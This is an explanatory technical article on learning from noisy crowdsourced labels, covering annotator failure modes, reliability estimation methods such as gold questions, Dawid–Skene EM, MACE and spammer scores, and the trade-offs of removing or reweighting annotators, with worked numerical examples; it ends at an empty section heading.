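# Training on labels from unreliable annotators: removal, reweighting and the clean-data oracle

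## How annotators fail and what can be done with their labels

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples with answers attached, such as photographs marked "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian", or comments marked "abusive" or "harmless". These answers are called labels, and whoever or whatever assigns them is called an annotator. Annotators are usually people, but a trained model or a fixed rule can also do the job. Large training sets need many annotators. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled photographs, contains roughly 14 million labels from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Companies that build language models also pay annotators to read two responses from a model and pick the better one. These choices, called preference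 labels, are used in the model's later training.

In a large group of annotators, some guess, some misread the instructions, and a few give wrong answers on purpose. Training on every label teaches the model their mistakes along with the correct labels. Developers can instead identify the annotators they suspect are unreliable and discard their labels, but they then have less data and lose some correct labels too.

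### One label per item, or several

In a large project, each annotator usually labels only part of the data. Under single labelling, one annotator labels each item and the developer keeps that label. Under repeated labelling, several annotators label the same item and the developer usually takes the majority answer. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, put the typical number of annotators per item at three or five. Commercial services sometimes use more. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, describe a project in which the annotation company Quality Match collected between five and twelve answers to each yes-or-no question about a cropped street photograph, with more for the questions that looked hard. In total, 94 people gave about a million answers, spending just under a second on each.

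With a fixed budget, labelling each item several times makes the labels more accurate but covers fewer items. A budget of 12,000 labels, the figure in *Clean or Annotate* (2021), covers 12,000 items labelled once or 4,000 items labelled three times. *MER 2026* (2026), on emotion recognition, offers preference labels of both kinds, one set with majority-voted answers on 574 items and another with a single annotator per item on 2,096 items.

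Whether a fixed budget is better spent on one label per item or several depends on how good the annotators are and how the developer uses their answers. Khetan and colleagues derived that, for two-way choices and equally good annotators, one label per item is best once annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, single labelling worked best even at much lower quality. In one simulation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only a fifth of the annotators were perfect and the rest guessed, so about 28% of single labels were correct. One label per item still produced the best model, provided the training method also estimated each annotator's quality from the model's own predictions. With an older estimation method that ignores those predictions, collecting five labels per item instead of one improved the result.

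More recent evidence also favours spreading labels across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels and found that a second additional label on an item improved prediction by well under half as much as the first. In simulations, spreading the labelling budget across items worked better than concentrating it on a few in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. The goal was broad coverage, and the paper warns against treating the result as a universal rule.

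The method of Khetan and colleagues needs training data that identifies the annotator who gave each label. Without these identifiers, no one can group a careless annotator's labels in a singly labelled dataset, so each label has to be judged on its own. Many datasets lack them. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail in what dataset builders release: one merged label per item, the spread of answers per item, every annotator's answers under an anonymous identifier, and those answers plus facts about the annotators' backgrounds. Most builders released only the merged label, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) still lists that practice as an obstacle. For medical data, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that randomised identifiers usually add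 little privacy risk, since the annotators are mostly professionals who gave informed consent.

Annotator identifiers help only when each annotator has given enough labels. According to *QuMAB* (2025), the 2,571 annotators of CIFAR-10H, a relabelled part of CIFAR-10, gave about 200 labels each. The average is about 42 in the image set LabelMe and around 8 in the medical-imaging set QUBIQ. The preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has 3,603 annotators with a median of 67 comparisons. Eight labels give very little evidence of an annotator's reliability, because someone answering two-way questions by tossing a coin gets at least six out of eight right about one time in seven.

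### Ways of being wrong

An annotator's reliability, p, is the probability that their label is correct. On a two-way choice, an annotator with p = 1 is always right, one with p = 0.5 does no better than chance, and one with p below 0.5 does worse than chance. Annotators who behave very differently can have the same p.

Annotators usually fail through honest error. In the two datasets that Liao and colleagues studied, 4% to 5% of answers disagreed with the majority, and three factors explained nearly all of the disagreement: ambiguous images, differences between annotators, and fatigue. The odds of a dissenting answer were at least 20 times as high for a small set of images and up to 54 times as high for the worst annotators. People also made more errors at the start and end of a long shift. An annotator's p is therefore an average over easy and hard items and over good and bad hours.

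Judging annotators by their agreement with others assumes that a correct answer exists. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 agreed with it only weakly (a Cohen's kappa below 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of those 27 may have been careless, but it is hard to believe that a third of the annotators were. A developer who scored them against the majority would be measuring conformity as much as skill. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe the same problem with votes on chatbot responses in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They distinguish apathetic votes, which are cast without care, from arbitrary votes, which are cast sincerely on a question of taste. Four motivated students with unlimited time agreed so little about answers to open-ended questions that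 low agreement could not be used to identify apathetic voters.

Random annotators give labels that carry no information about the item. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, call them spammers and note that they may not even have looked at the item. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, sort them by habit: some choose the same answer nearly every time, some alternate in a repeated pattern, and some guess each time. The first two habits produce patterns in the sequence of answers. Ba and colleagues simulated annotators with up to 80 questions each and set their test to flag 5% of honest annotators. It missed under 1% of the fixed-answer annotators and about 5% of the alternators, but it missed 82% of the guessers, because honest answers to a shuffled list of questions also lack a pattern.

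An annotator who always gives the same answer can still have a high p. In one of Liao and colleagues' datasets, 94% of all responses were "yes", so someone who pressed "yes" on every image would look about 94% reliable while contributing nothing. This problem shows up in the confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the probability that the annotator chooses each label. On a two-way choice, a perfect annotator's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the guesser's are both (0.5, 0.5), and those of the person who always says "yes" are both (1, 0). Whenever the rows match, the label does not depend on the truth, whatever the value of p.

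Adversarial annotators choose wrong labels on purpose, which pushes p below one half. The simplest strategy is to invert every answer. An honest person who has confused the "yes" and "no" keys produces the same labels, so a low p does not prove malice. Collusion is harder to handle. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on annotators making their mistakes independently. If two of the three people who label an item have agreed on a wrong answer, the third cannot outvote them. Coordinated groups can also concentrate on one kind of item.

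### Diluting the signal and cancelling it

If an annotator who is correct with probability p = 0.9 labels 100 nearly identical items once each, and the true label is always A, the expected result is 90 As and 10 Bs. If a second annotator labels another 100 such items by tossing a coin, the expected total is 140 As and 60 Bs. A's expected lead is still 80, but it is now 80 out of 200 labels rather than 100, and the coin tosses add random variation.

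If an annotator with p = 0.1 labels the second hundred, they add 10 As and 90 Bs. The total becomes 100 to 100, and a model can learn nothing from these items. In general, each label adds an average of 2p − 1 to the true answer's lead, which is 0.8 for the careful annotator, 0 for the coin-tosser and −0.8 for the inverter, so one consistent inverter cancels out one careful annotator.

An annotator who always answers B falls between the two. On these items the total would be 90 to 110 and the model would learn the wrong class, but on items that are truly B the same answers would help. Fixed answers bias the model towards one class, and a balanced average can hide that bias.

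An example with ten annotators shows how the types mix. Each annotator labels a separate set of 1,000 items on a two-way choice, so the project has 10,000 items with one label each. The counts are averages.

| Annotators | Reliability p | Labels | Wrong labels | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six careful | 0.9 | 6,000 | 600 | +4,800 |
| Two weak | 0.6 | 2,000 | 800 | +400 |
| One random | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
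| One adversarial | 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 | −800 |
| All ten | 0.72 (mean) | 10,000 | 2,800 | +4,400 |

Overall, 28% of the labels are wrong. The adversarial annotator supplies a tenth of the labels and nearly a third of the errors. Together, the two weak annotators make more errors than the random one, but their labels are still right more often than wrong. If the project had bought three labels per item, it would have covered about 3,333 items, and the majority of three randomly drawn annotators would have been right about 82% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels.

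### Four responses

A developer can train on all the labels as if they were equally good, which researchers use as the naive baseline. Removal discards all labels from the annotators judged worst. Removing the random and the adversarial annotator leaves 8,000 labels, of which 17.5% are wrong. Reweighting keeps an annotator's labels but weights their influence on training according to the annotator's estimated reliability. Removal is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

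The remaining option is to invert the labels of anyone who does worse than chance. Flipping the adversarial annotator's answers turns p = 0.1 into p = 0.9 and cuts the overall error rate from 28% to 20% without discarding any items. But mistakenly flipping the answers of an honest annotator with p = 0.6 lowers p to 0.4, and with ten classes, knowing that a label is wrong still leaves nine candidates. Researchers often compare these responses with a clean-data oracle, a model trained with the same method on all the items with correct labels, which nobody has in practice.

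The best evidence on what researchers do comes from natural-language processing. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 conference and journal papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers reported some filtering after collection for 28.1% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 23.9% in 2022–2025. Majority voting settled disagreements in 14.1% of tasks in the first period and 12.0% in the second. Weighted voting, which counts some annotators' votes more than others', appeared in three tasks and two tasks respectively.

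These rates overstate how often researchers remove annotators, because the filtering category covers any quality control after collection, including the removal of faulty items. Two human readers coding the same paper also agreed on this category only a little better than chance before they settled their differences. Many of the tasks served to evaluate models rather than build datasets, and the keyword search that found the papers did not yield a representative sample. The fall from 28.1% to 23.9% may reflect a drop in the use of crowd workers, whom researchers filter most, rather than a loss of interest in filtering. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in the first period and only 25.0% in the second.

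The weighted-voting count may miss much of the reweighting that goes on, because it covers only votes merged into a final label and the survey has no category for weights applied during training. Across the eight years, the survey found reports of some filtering for 669 tasks and of weighted votes for five.

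## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Removal and reweighting both start from an estimate of each annotator's reliability. The most direct way to estimate it is to test annotators on items with known answers. Without such items, developers must compare annotators with one another or with a model trained on the same doubtful labels, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Gold questions

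Gold questions are items with known answers that a developer mixes in with the ordinary ones, without telling annotators which are which. The share that an annotator gets right estimates p and does not depend on anyone else's answers.

With few gold questions, luck matters a lot. On two-way questions, a random annotator gets at least 12 of 20 right about 25% of the time, and at least 60 of 100 about 3% of the time. With a pass mark of 12 out of 20, an annotator with p = 0.6 would also fail about 40% of the time. Reducing the chance of passing a random annotator to 5% and the chance of failing one with p = 0.6 to 20% takes roughly 150 gold questions per annotator. Careful annotators are much easier to recognise, because someone with p = 0.9 scores below 12 out of 20 less than once in a thousand tests.

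The tests used to screen annotators in practice can be very short. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, recruited eight people to label anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They used attention checks, which tell the annotator which answers to select. They excluded one recruit who got two of three checks right, because the pass mark was 80%. With three checks, passing requires a perfect score, and someone who reads nine comments in ten attentively would fail 27% of the time. Attention checks also test only whether people read the text, not whether they judge it well. The researchers excluded a second recruit who passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13).

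Every gold question uses up an answer that could have gone to an unlabelled item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, analysed this trade-off for numerical estimates such as prices, where each annotator tends to guess too high or too low by a personal amount. If each annotator answers ℓ questions and k of them are gold, the squared error of the combined answers is proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). The best k is close to √ℓ, and for 100 questions it is nine. If annotators differ in how erratic they are as well as in their bias, the best k rises to about √(3ℓ).

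These figures assume that only the gold questions count towards an annotator's score. When the ordinary answers count too, the best number of gold questions per annotator falls to about ℓ/√n, where n is the number of items to be estimated. With ℓ = 100 answers per annotator and n = 10,000 items, that is one gold question. Both rules minimise the average error of the final answers, but a developer who wants to decide fairly whether to drop a particular annotator needs many more gold questions.

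Gold questions also have to resemble the rest of the work. If they are easier, or if annotators learn to recognise them, the score overstates p.

### Agreement with other annotators

When several annotators label the same items, a developer can count how often each one agrees with the others. On a two-way choice, two annotators with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ who err independently agree with probability ½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). If the ten annotators from the earlier example had all labelled the same items, then on average each careful annotator would agree with the other nine 66% of the time, each weak one 55%, the random one 50% and the adversarial one 27%. Agreement ranks the annotators correctly by reliability, but the 30-point gap in reliability between careful and weak annotators becomes an 11-point gap in agreement, which takes more items to detect.

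Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this pattern in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*. They call it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families, because good annotators resemble one another while each bad one is wrong in a different way. An annotator's expected distance from the others equals their own expected distance from the truth, plus the average expected distance from the truth across annotators, minus a term that grows when their errors point the same way as everyone else's.

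For two-way labels, an annotator with error rate f in a group with mean error rate μ disagrees with the others at rate f + μ − 2fμ. At μ = 0.28, ten extra points of error add only 4.4 points of disagreement. At μ = 0.5 they add none, and above 0.5 worse annotators agree with the group more than better ones do. If nothing is known about how the errors arise, disagreement guarantees only a coarse separation. An annotator with more than nine times the average error will look worse, in expectation, than one with below-average error, and Meir and colleagues show that no tighter separation is possible.

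Raw agreement is also inflated when one answer dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest value that difference could take: (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). Kappa can overcorrect, however. If two annotators each say "yes" to 94% of images and agree on 92% of them, chance agreement is about 89% and kappa is only 0.29.

In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) used three language datasets with expert answers to correlate each annotator's agreement score with the share of items that annotator labelled correctly. For raw agreement, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. For kappa, they were 0.70 and 0.80 on two of the datasets but 0.13 on the third, a word-sense task in which nearly everyone was right and used the same few labels. Hovy and colleagues also point out that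 dropping the annotator who agrees least always raises the agreement of the rest, whatever the quality of that person's work, so the score can't be used to decide when to stop removing annotators.

Agreement between the same two people can also change a lot. In the TikTok project, one pair of annotators had a kappa of 0.52 on the 200 pilot comments and 0.27 on the comments they shared in the main round. Average agreement also varied by topic, from 56% on comments about violent crime to 95% on slogans supporting the far-right AfD party. An annotator who happens to get more of the contested comments will therefore look less reliable.

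### The Dawid–Skene model

Simple agreement scores weight every annotator's vote equally, although agreement with a reliable annotator should count for more. Nobody knows in advance which annotators are reliable, so Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. They applied the method to patient records, where the patient's true response was unavailable.

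In their model, an item belongs to class k with probability qₖ. Annotator j, faced with an item of class k, gives label l with probability πⱼ(k, l), which is one entry of that annotator's confusion matrix. Once the true class is fixed, annotators err independently of one another. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed labels, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ qₖ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i. The inner product runs over the annotators who labelled the item, the sum over its possible true classes, and the outer product over all items. The best estimates are the values of q and π that make L largest. Maximising L directly is usually intractable, so Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps:

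1. Infer the true labels. For each item, compute qₖ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) for every class k, then divide by the total over all classes. The result, Tᵢ(k), is the probability that item i belongs to class k.
2. Re-estimate the confusion matrices. The new πⱼ(k, l) is the sum of Tᵢ(k) over the items to which annotator j gave label l, divided by the sum of Tᵢ(k) over all the items that j labelled. The new qₖ is the average of Tᵢ(k).

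The first guess is usually the majority vote. In the table below, annotators A, B and C each labelled the same 200 items "yes" or "no".

| Votes (A, B, C) | Items | Majority | Probability of "yes" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 45 | yes | 0.99 |
| yes, yes, no | 21 | yes | 0.87 |
| yes, no, yes | 21 | yes | 0.87 |
| no, yes, yes | 13 | yes | 0.68 |
| yes, no, no | 13 | no | 0.32 |
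| no, yes, no | 21 | no | 0.13 |
| no, no, yes | 21 | no | 0.13 |
| no, no, no | 45 | no | 0.01 |

The majority vote is "yes" on 100 items and "no" on the other 100. A disagrees with the majority on 13 items in each class, and B and C each disagree with it on 21 in each class. A's initial confusion matrix therefore has the rows (0.87, 0.13) and (0.13, 0.87), and B's and C's each have the rows (0.79, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.79).

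On 13 items, A said "no" and the other two said "yes". If the truth is "yes", these votes have probability 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, and multiplying by q = 0.5 gives 0.041. If the truth is "no", the corresponding product is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.019. The probability of "yes" is 0.041/(0.041 + 0.019), about 0.68, so the majority label is still more likely but no longer certain.

The second step repeats the marking with these probabilities in place of the majority answers. The expected number of true "yes" items is still 100. A said "yes" to about 85 of them (45 × 0.99 + 42 × 0.87 + 13 × 0.32), so A's estimated reliability becomes 0.85. The estimates for B and C drop further, from 0.79 to 0.74. The first marking overestimated their reliability because any majority that overruled A was just their own two votes.

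Annotators with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 would, on average, produce the counts in the table, and further rounds move the estimates towards those reliabilities. The probability of "yes" for the 13 disputed items falls below one half in the seventh round and ends at 0.38, so A's single vote outweighs the other two. Dawid and Skene described EM as "a slow but sure way" to get the estimates.

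Ibrahim and colleagues note that EM reaches only a local optimum, so a bad starting point can produce poor estimates. Still, it did well from an ordinary starting point on three datasets labelled through Mechanical Turk. The share of wrong labels fell from 34.9% under majority voting to 30.0% with EM on a text-retrieval task, from 21.3% to 12.0% on bird photographs, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Starting EM from more elaborate estimates changed these figures by less than half a percentage point. Three methods built on simpler models of the annotators did worse than majority voting on the text-retrieval data, with error rates between 43% and 52%.

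Estimating a full confusion matrix takes a lot of labels. The matrix has two free entries with two classes but 90 with ten, so the 200 labels per annotator in CIFAR-10H come to about two per entry. The "one-coin" version of the model has a single parameter p for each annotator and assumes errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. It needs far less data, but it cannot represent someone who only ever confuses cats with dogs.

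The independence assumption is harder to relax. If several annotators mislabel a misleading photograph in the same way, the model treats their agreement as independent confirmation of the wrong answer and raises its estimate of their reliability. Some extensions add a difficulty parameter for each item or group annotators who tend to make the same errors, but this adds more quantities to estimate.

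### MACE and the spammer score

Hovy and colleagues proposed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which also infers true labels and annotator quality together but uses fewer numbers per annotator, ten instead of 90 when there are ten classes. On each item, annotator j gives the correct label with probability θⱼ. Otherwise the annotator ignores the item and draws a label from a personal spamming pattern, ξⱼ. Someone who always answers "yes" has θ = 0 and a pattern entirely on "yes", while someone who guesses uniformly at random has θ = 0 and an even pattern.

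The model assumes that annotators who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but they accept it to focus on labels unrelated to the truth. The model cannot represent a conscientious annotator who confuses two particular classes, or an adversarial one who inverts every answer, since θ cannot go below zero.

On two of the three language datasets, θ correlated with annotators' true accuracy better than raw agreement did (0.87 and 0.88), but on the third, a word-sense task, its correlation was only 0.44. Hovy and colleagues then added a prior, a starting assumption that θ is probably near 0 or near 1 because people either try or do not. This raised the correlations to between 0.90 and 0.91 on all three datasets. A developer could use θ to choose which annotators to drop, but MACE keeps them all and weights their votes.

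Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, condense a confusion matrix into a single spammer score. On a two-way choice, let α be the probability that the annotator says "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β the probability of "no" when the truth is "no". The score is

S = (α + β − 1)²

α + β − 1 is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for anyone whose labels do not depend on the true class, such as someone who tosses a coin or always says "yes". Under MACE's assumptions, it equals θ, so the two measures rank annotators identically on a two-way choice.

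Plain error rates can rank annotators in the wrong order. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a project that sorted websites by how suitable they were for children. In a two-class version, 85% of sites were harmless. An annotator who marked everything harmless was wrong 15% of the time, while one who was right on 80% of sites of each kind was wrong 20% of the time. Their spammer scores are 0 and 0.36 respectively, which correctly ranks the second annotator higher.

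Error rates can also make a useful annotator look unreliable. In a task with four classes from "general audience" to "porn", one legitimate annotator, the chief executive of an advertising-safety firm, was consistently too strict by about one level and mislabeled 73% of sites. Yet three of the four labels this annotator used left no doubt about the true class. Raykar and Yu extend their score to K classes by summing the squared differences between every pair of rows in the confusion matrix and dividing by K(K − 1). The executive scores 0.75.

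The score is a square, so it does not separate careful annotators from adversarial ones. Reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.64. Raykar and Yu intended this, since the labels of an annotator who consistently inverts them are informative once flipped, but a developer has to check the sign of α + β − 1 before using them. Squaring also makes sampling noise look like skill. A random annotator tested on ten items of each class scores 0.05 on average instead of 0, which is higher than the true score of 0.04 for someone with p = 0.6.

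### One label per item

Dawid–Skene fails completely under single labelling. The majority vote on each item is its only label, so every annotator appears perfect. The next round then leaves the labels and the reliability estimates unchanged.

Khetan and colleagues use a classifier's predictions in place of the missing second label. They first train the classifier on the raw labels, then estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing that annotator's labels with the classifier's predictions. They use these matrices to compute the probability of each true class for every item, as in the first step of Dawid–Skene. They then retrain the classifier, counting each item towards every class in proportion to that probability. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

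This works because a classifier has to find patterns that hold across many items, and random errors do not form such patterns. In the ten-annotator example, if the first classifier is right on 95% of items, it would agree with the careful annotators 86% of the time, the weak ones 59%, the random one 50% and the adversarial one 14%. These gaps are wider than those found by comparing annotators with each other, because the classifier is more reliable than the average annotator.

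The comparison is useless if the classifier has memorised its training labels, because then it agrees with every annotator. Khetan and colleagues' method therefore needs a model that fits correctly labelled items well and wrongly labelled ones badly. It also assumes that some classifier of the chosen kind could label everything correctly, that each annotator's errors depend only on the true class, and that annotators receive items at random. If one doctor labelled only the blurred scans, for example, the last assumption would fail, and the classifier's mistakes on those scans would count against the doctor. Each annotator must also label many items. With two classes, the formal guarantee requires millions of labels for 100 annotators, far more than the experiments used.

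The method did much better than that guarantee suggests. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 100 simulated annotators who were either perfect or guessing, it used one label per image to train a model nearly as accurate as one trained with the annotators' true confusion matrices. Its advantage shrank when each simulated annotator was perfect on some classes and guessed on others, and disappeared when each image had many labels. On real annotations of everyday photographs from MS-COCO, with about nine annotators per image, it barely beat Dawid–Skene. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.451, compared with 0.447 for Dawid–Skene and 0.433 for majority voting.

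Annotators who are either perfect or guessing are an easy case. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) simulated four annotators on CIFAR-10. One was either perfect or guessing, one mixed up similar classes such as cats and dogs, one confused neighbouring classes in the list, and one was adversarial. Overall, 45% of their labels were correct. With one label per image, ordinary training reached 36% accuracy, the method of Khetan and colleagues 56%, and Tanno and colleagues' method 78%. Tanno and colleagues' method trains the classifier and the confusion matrices together instead of in turns, and its errors in estimating the matrices were about a quarter as large as those of Khetan and colleagues' method.

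They also tried it on 240,000 heart-ultrasound images, each labelled by only some of the annotators. The estimated skill levels separated the six trained sonographers from two non-experts.

### Why labels alone cannot identify the truth

Without gold questions, no method can determine from the votes alone whether annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong, however much data it has. In the worked example, A, B and C had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 on 200 items. The votes would be just as probable if every true label were the opposite and the reliabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. For example, under the original reliabilities, the votes "no", "yes", "yes" have a probability of 0.049 if the truth is "yes" and 0.081 if it is "no". Under the second set, these two probabilities are swapped. The classes are equally common, so the overall probability of the votes is the same in both cases.

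Inverting all the true labels and all the reliabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged for every item and every dataset, because it only reorders the terms in the likelihood's sum. Ten classes can be renamed in more than 3.6 million ways, all of which fit the data equally well.

Starting EM from a majority vote assumes that annotators are right on average. When they are not, EM returns inverted answers with full confidence. If four of ten annotators have p = 0.9 and six have p = 0.1, it will estimate that the six are excellent and the four adversarial. A classifier trained on the same labels would also learn the inverted answers.

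Tanno and colleagues point out that single labelling adds a further ambiguity, because infinitely many pairs of classifier and confusion matrices can reproduce the same labels. If 80% of an annotator's labels are correct, they can be explained by a perfect classifier and an annotator estimated to be 80% reliable, by a classifier that has learned to reproduce the errors and an annotator estimated to be perfect, or by anything in between. Their method favours the solution that attributes as much error to the annotators as is consistent with the labels.

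They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model matches each annotator's labels exactly and the annotators, taken together, give each class's label to more items of that class than of any other single class. With many classes, the second condition can hold even when most labels are wrong. In simulations on handwritten digits, with five annotators who each confused every digit with one fixed alternative, it held at an average reliability of 0.3 and failed at 0.25. Where it failed, the accuracy of every method they compared dropped steeply.

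For two-way choices, Ibrahim and colleagues show that knowing one annotator to be better than chance is enough to rule out the inverted account. A few gold questions can establish that an annotator is better than chance, because they only have to distinguish between two possible reliabilities. If the labels imply that the annotator's reliability is either 0.9 or 0.1, the majority result on three gold questions indicates the wrong one less than 3% of the time.

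## Removing the worst annotators

Removal starts with a reliability score for each annotator, which may come from gold questions, agreement between annotators or a fitted model. The developer ranks the annotators, chooses a minimum score or a number k to drop, deletes every label from the dropped annotators, and retrains the model from scratch on the remaining labels. The last step, which is easy to skip, is to check how many correct labels and items were lost and how much coverage of each class fell.

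In the earlier example, ten annotators each labelled a separate set of 1,000 items. Dropping them from the worst upwards has these effects on average:

| Annotators dropped | Labels left | Wrong labels left | Error rate | Correct labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,800 | 28% | 0 |
| The adversarial one | 9,000 | 1,900 | 21% | 100 |
| Also the random one | 8,000 | 1,400 | 17.5% | 600 |
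| Also one weak one | 7,000 | 1,000 | 14% | 1,200 |
| Also the other weak one | 6,000 | 600 | 10% | 1,800 |
| Also one careful one | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 2,700 |

The first removal discards 900 wrong labels and only 100 correct ones. Removing the random annotator discards 500 of each, and removing a weak annotator discards 600 correct labels and 400 wrong ones. The fifth removal has no benefit. Only careful annotators are left by then, all equally good, so removing one discards 900 correct labels while the error rate stays at 10%. The model also loses 1,000 items that nobody else labelled.

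The error rate falls until the fourth removal, but the surplus of correct over wrong labels peaks earlier, at 5,200 after one or two removals, and is down to 4,800 after four. A developer who looked only at the error rate would drop both weak annotators, but one who was short of data might want to keep them. Training a model at each cut-off and testing it on held-out items with known answers can show which cut-off works best.

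The table assumes that the developer knows the true ranking. With 20 gold questions per annotator, the random annotator would outscore any particular weak one about one time in five. If the developer then dropped the adversarial annotator and a weak one, keeping the random one, the error rate would be only slightly higher, at 18.75% rather than 17.5%. Keeping the random annotator and dropping a careful one would raise the error rate more, but their scores are far enough apart that this rarely happens.

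### Choosing the cut-off

Removing a fixed share of annotators, such as the worst tenth, excludes somebody even when everyone is careful. Cut-offs based on the spread of scores have the same weakness. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, 2018) measure how much each annotator agrees with the other annotators and with their combined answers. They mark people as spammers when these scores fall outside the task's standard deviation. If a score followed a bell curve, about 16% of annotators would be more than one standard deviation below the mean, however good the group was. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore also check a sample of the results by hand.

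A pass mark on gold questions avoids this problem, since everyone can pass, but many projects have too few gold questions to set one fairly.

When the score depends on agreement, it helps to remove annotators in stages and rescore the rest each time, because the remaining annotators become easier to tell apart. In the ten-annotator example, an annotator with an error rate ten points higher than another's disagrees with the group only 4.4 points more at first, but 6.5 points more once the adversarial and random annotators are gone.

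Raykar and Yu built an algorithm, SpEM, around this kind of repetition. They considered the obvious procedure of estimating everyone's quality, dropping the spammers and fitting the model again, but found it hard to control, because it leaves open who counts as a spammer and how many to remove. SpEM begins with the assumption that each annotator is probably a spammer. On a two-way choice, it gives annotator j's two accuracy rates, α and β, a prior proportional to

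exp(−λⱼ(α + β − 1)²/2)

The prior is highest at α + β − 1 = 0, where the labels carry no information. SpEM estimates λⱼ, which sets how strongly the prior pulls annotator j toward that point, from the data. At λⱼ = 0 the prior has no effect and the method reduces to Dawid–Skene. A large λⱼ means that there was little evidence that the annotator's labels carry information. SpEM drops annotators whose λⱼ exceeds a threshold, estimates the true labels from the rest, and repeats.

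On simulated and real data, SpEM was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used significantly fewer annotators. It still needs a threshold, but thresholding λⱼ is better than thresholding the raw spammer score, which is above zero for a random annotator with few labels. SpEM also keeps adversarial annotators who consistently invert their answers, since the fitted model can flip those answers back.

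### Pruning with one label per item

In *Vox Populi*, Dekel and Shamir (2009) studied a less favourable case. Each item has one label, and the number of annotators grows with the number of items, so each person supplies only a handful of labels, too few to assess anyone reliably. They showed, through theoretical analysis and experiments, that a simple and efficient algorithm can still prune low-quality annotators and improve the training set.

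A crude pruning rule shows how this is possible. Suppose the 10,000 labels in the running example came from 1,250 people who gave eight labels each, in the same mix of careful, weak, random and adversarial annotators. The developer compares each person's labels with the predictions of a classifier that is right on 95% of items, and drops everyone who agrees with it on four or fewer of their eight labels. This removes about 2% of the careful annotators, 43% of the weak ones, 64% of the random ones and nearly all the adversarial ones.

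The rule is poor at picking out which annotators to remove. It drops many weak annotators whose labels were worth having and keeps more than a third of those who label at random. Still, 74% of the labels remain, and the share that are wrong falls from 28% to about 14%. This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes.

A companion paper, Dekel and Shamir's *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (2009), explains why repeated labelling is sometimes impossible. In a search engine's logs, each click acts as a label and each user as an annotator, and the company does not choose who searches for what. People who want to promote a web page can also pose as many users and click on it.

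The paper includes a bound on how much there is to gain from removal. It treats every annotator as either good or evil and assumes that the good ones supplied most of the data. Evil annotators may collude, but they do not know which items the good ones labelled. The benchmark is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, trained only on the good annotators' labels. Perfect removal would produce exactly this model. Training on everyone's labels instead raises the model's loss on the good labels by at most

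(E/G)(1 + R‖w‖)

where E and G are the numbers of evil and good labels, R bounds the length of an item's feature vector, and ‖w‖ is the length of the benchmark model's weight vector. With a tenth of the labels evil, E/G is 1/9, and with a quarter it is 1/3. When bad labels are few, perfect removal can therefore gain only a little, unless R‖w‖ is large.

The algorithm in that paper limits how much any one annotator's labels can influence the classifier, without removing any annotators. The limit is needed because the labels that the classifier cannot fit influence it most. In an example with 1,000 items and 40 annotators, 10 of them evil, the chance is over 93% that the limit affects none of the 30 good annotators, even though each gave only 25 labels.

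### Filters tested on real spammers

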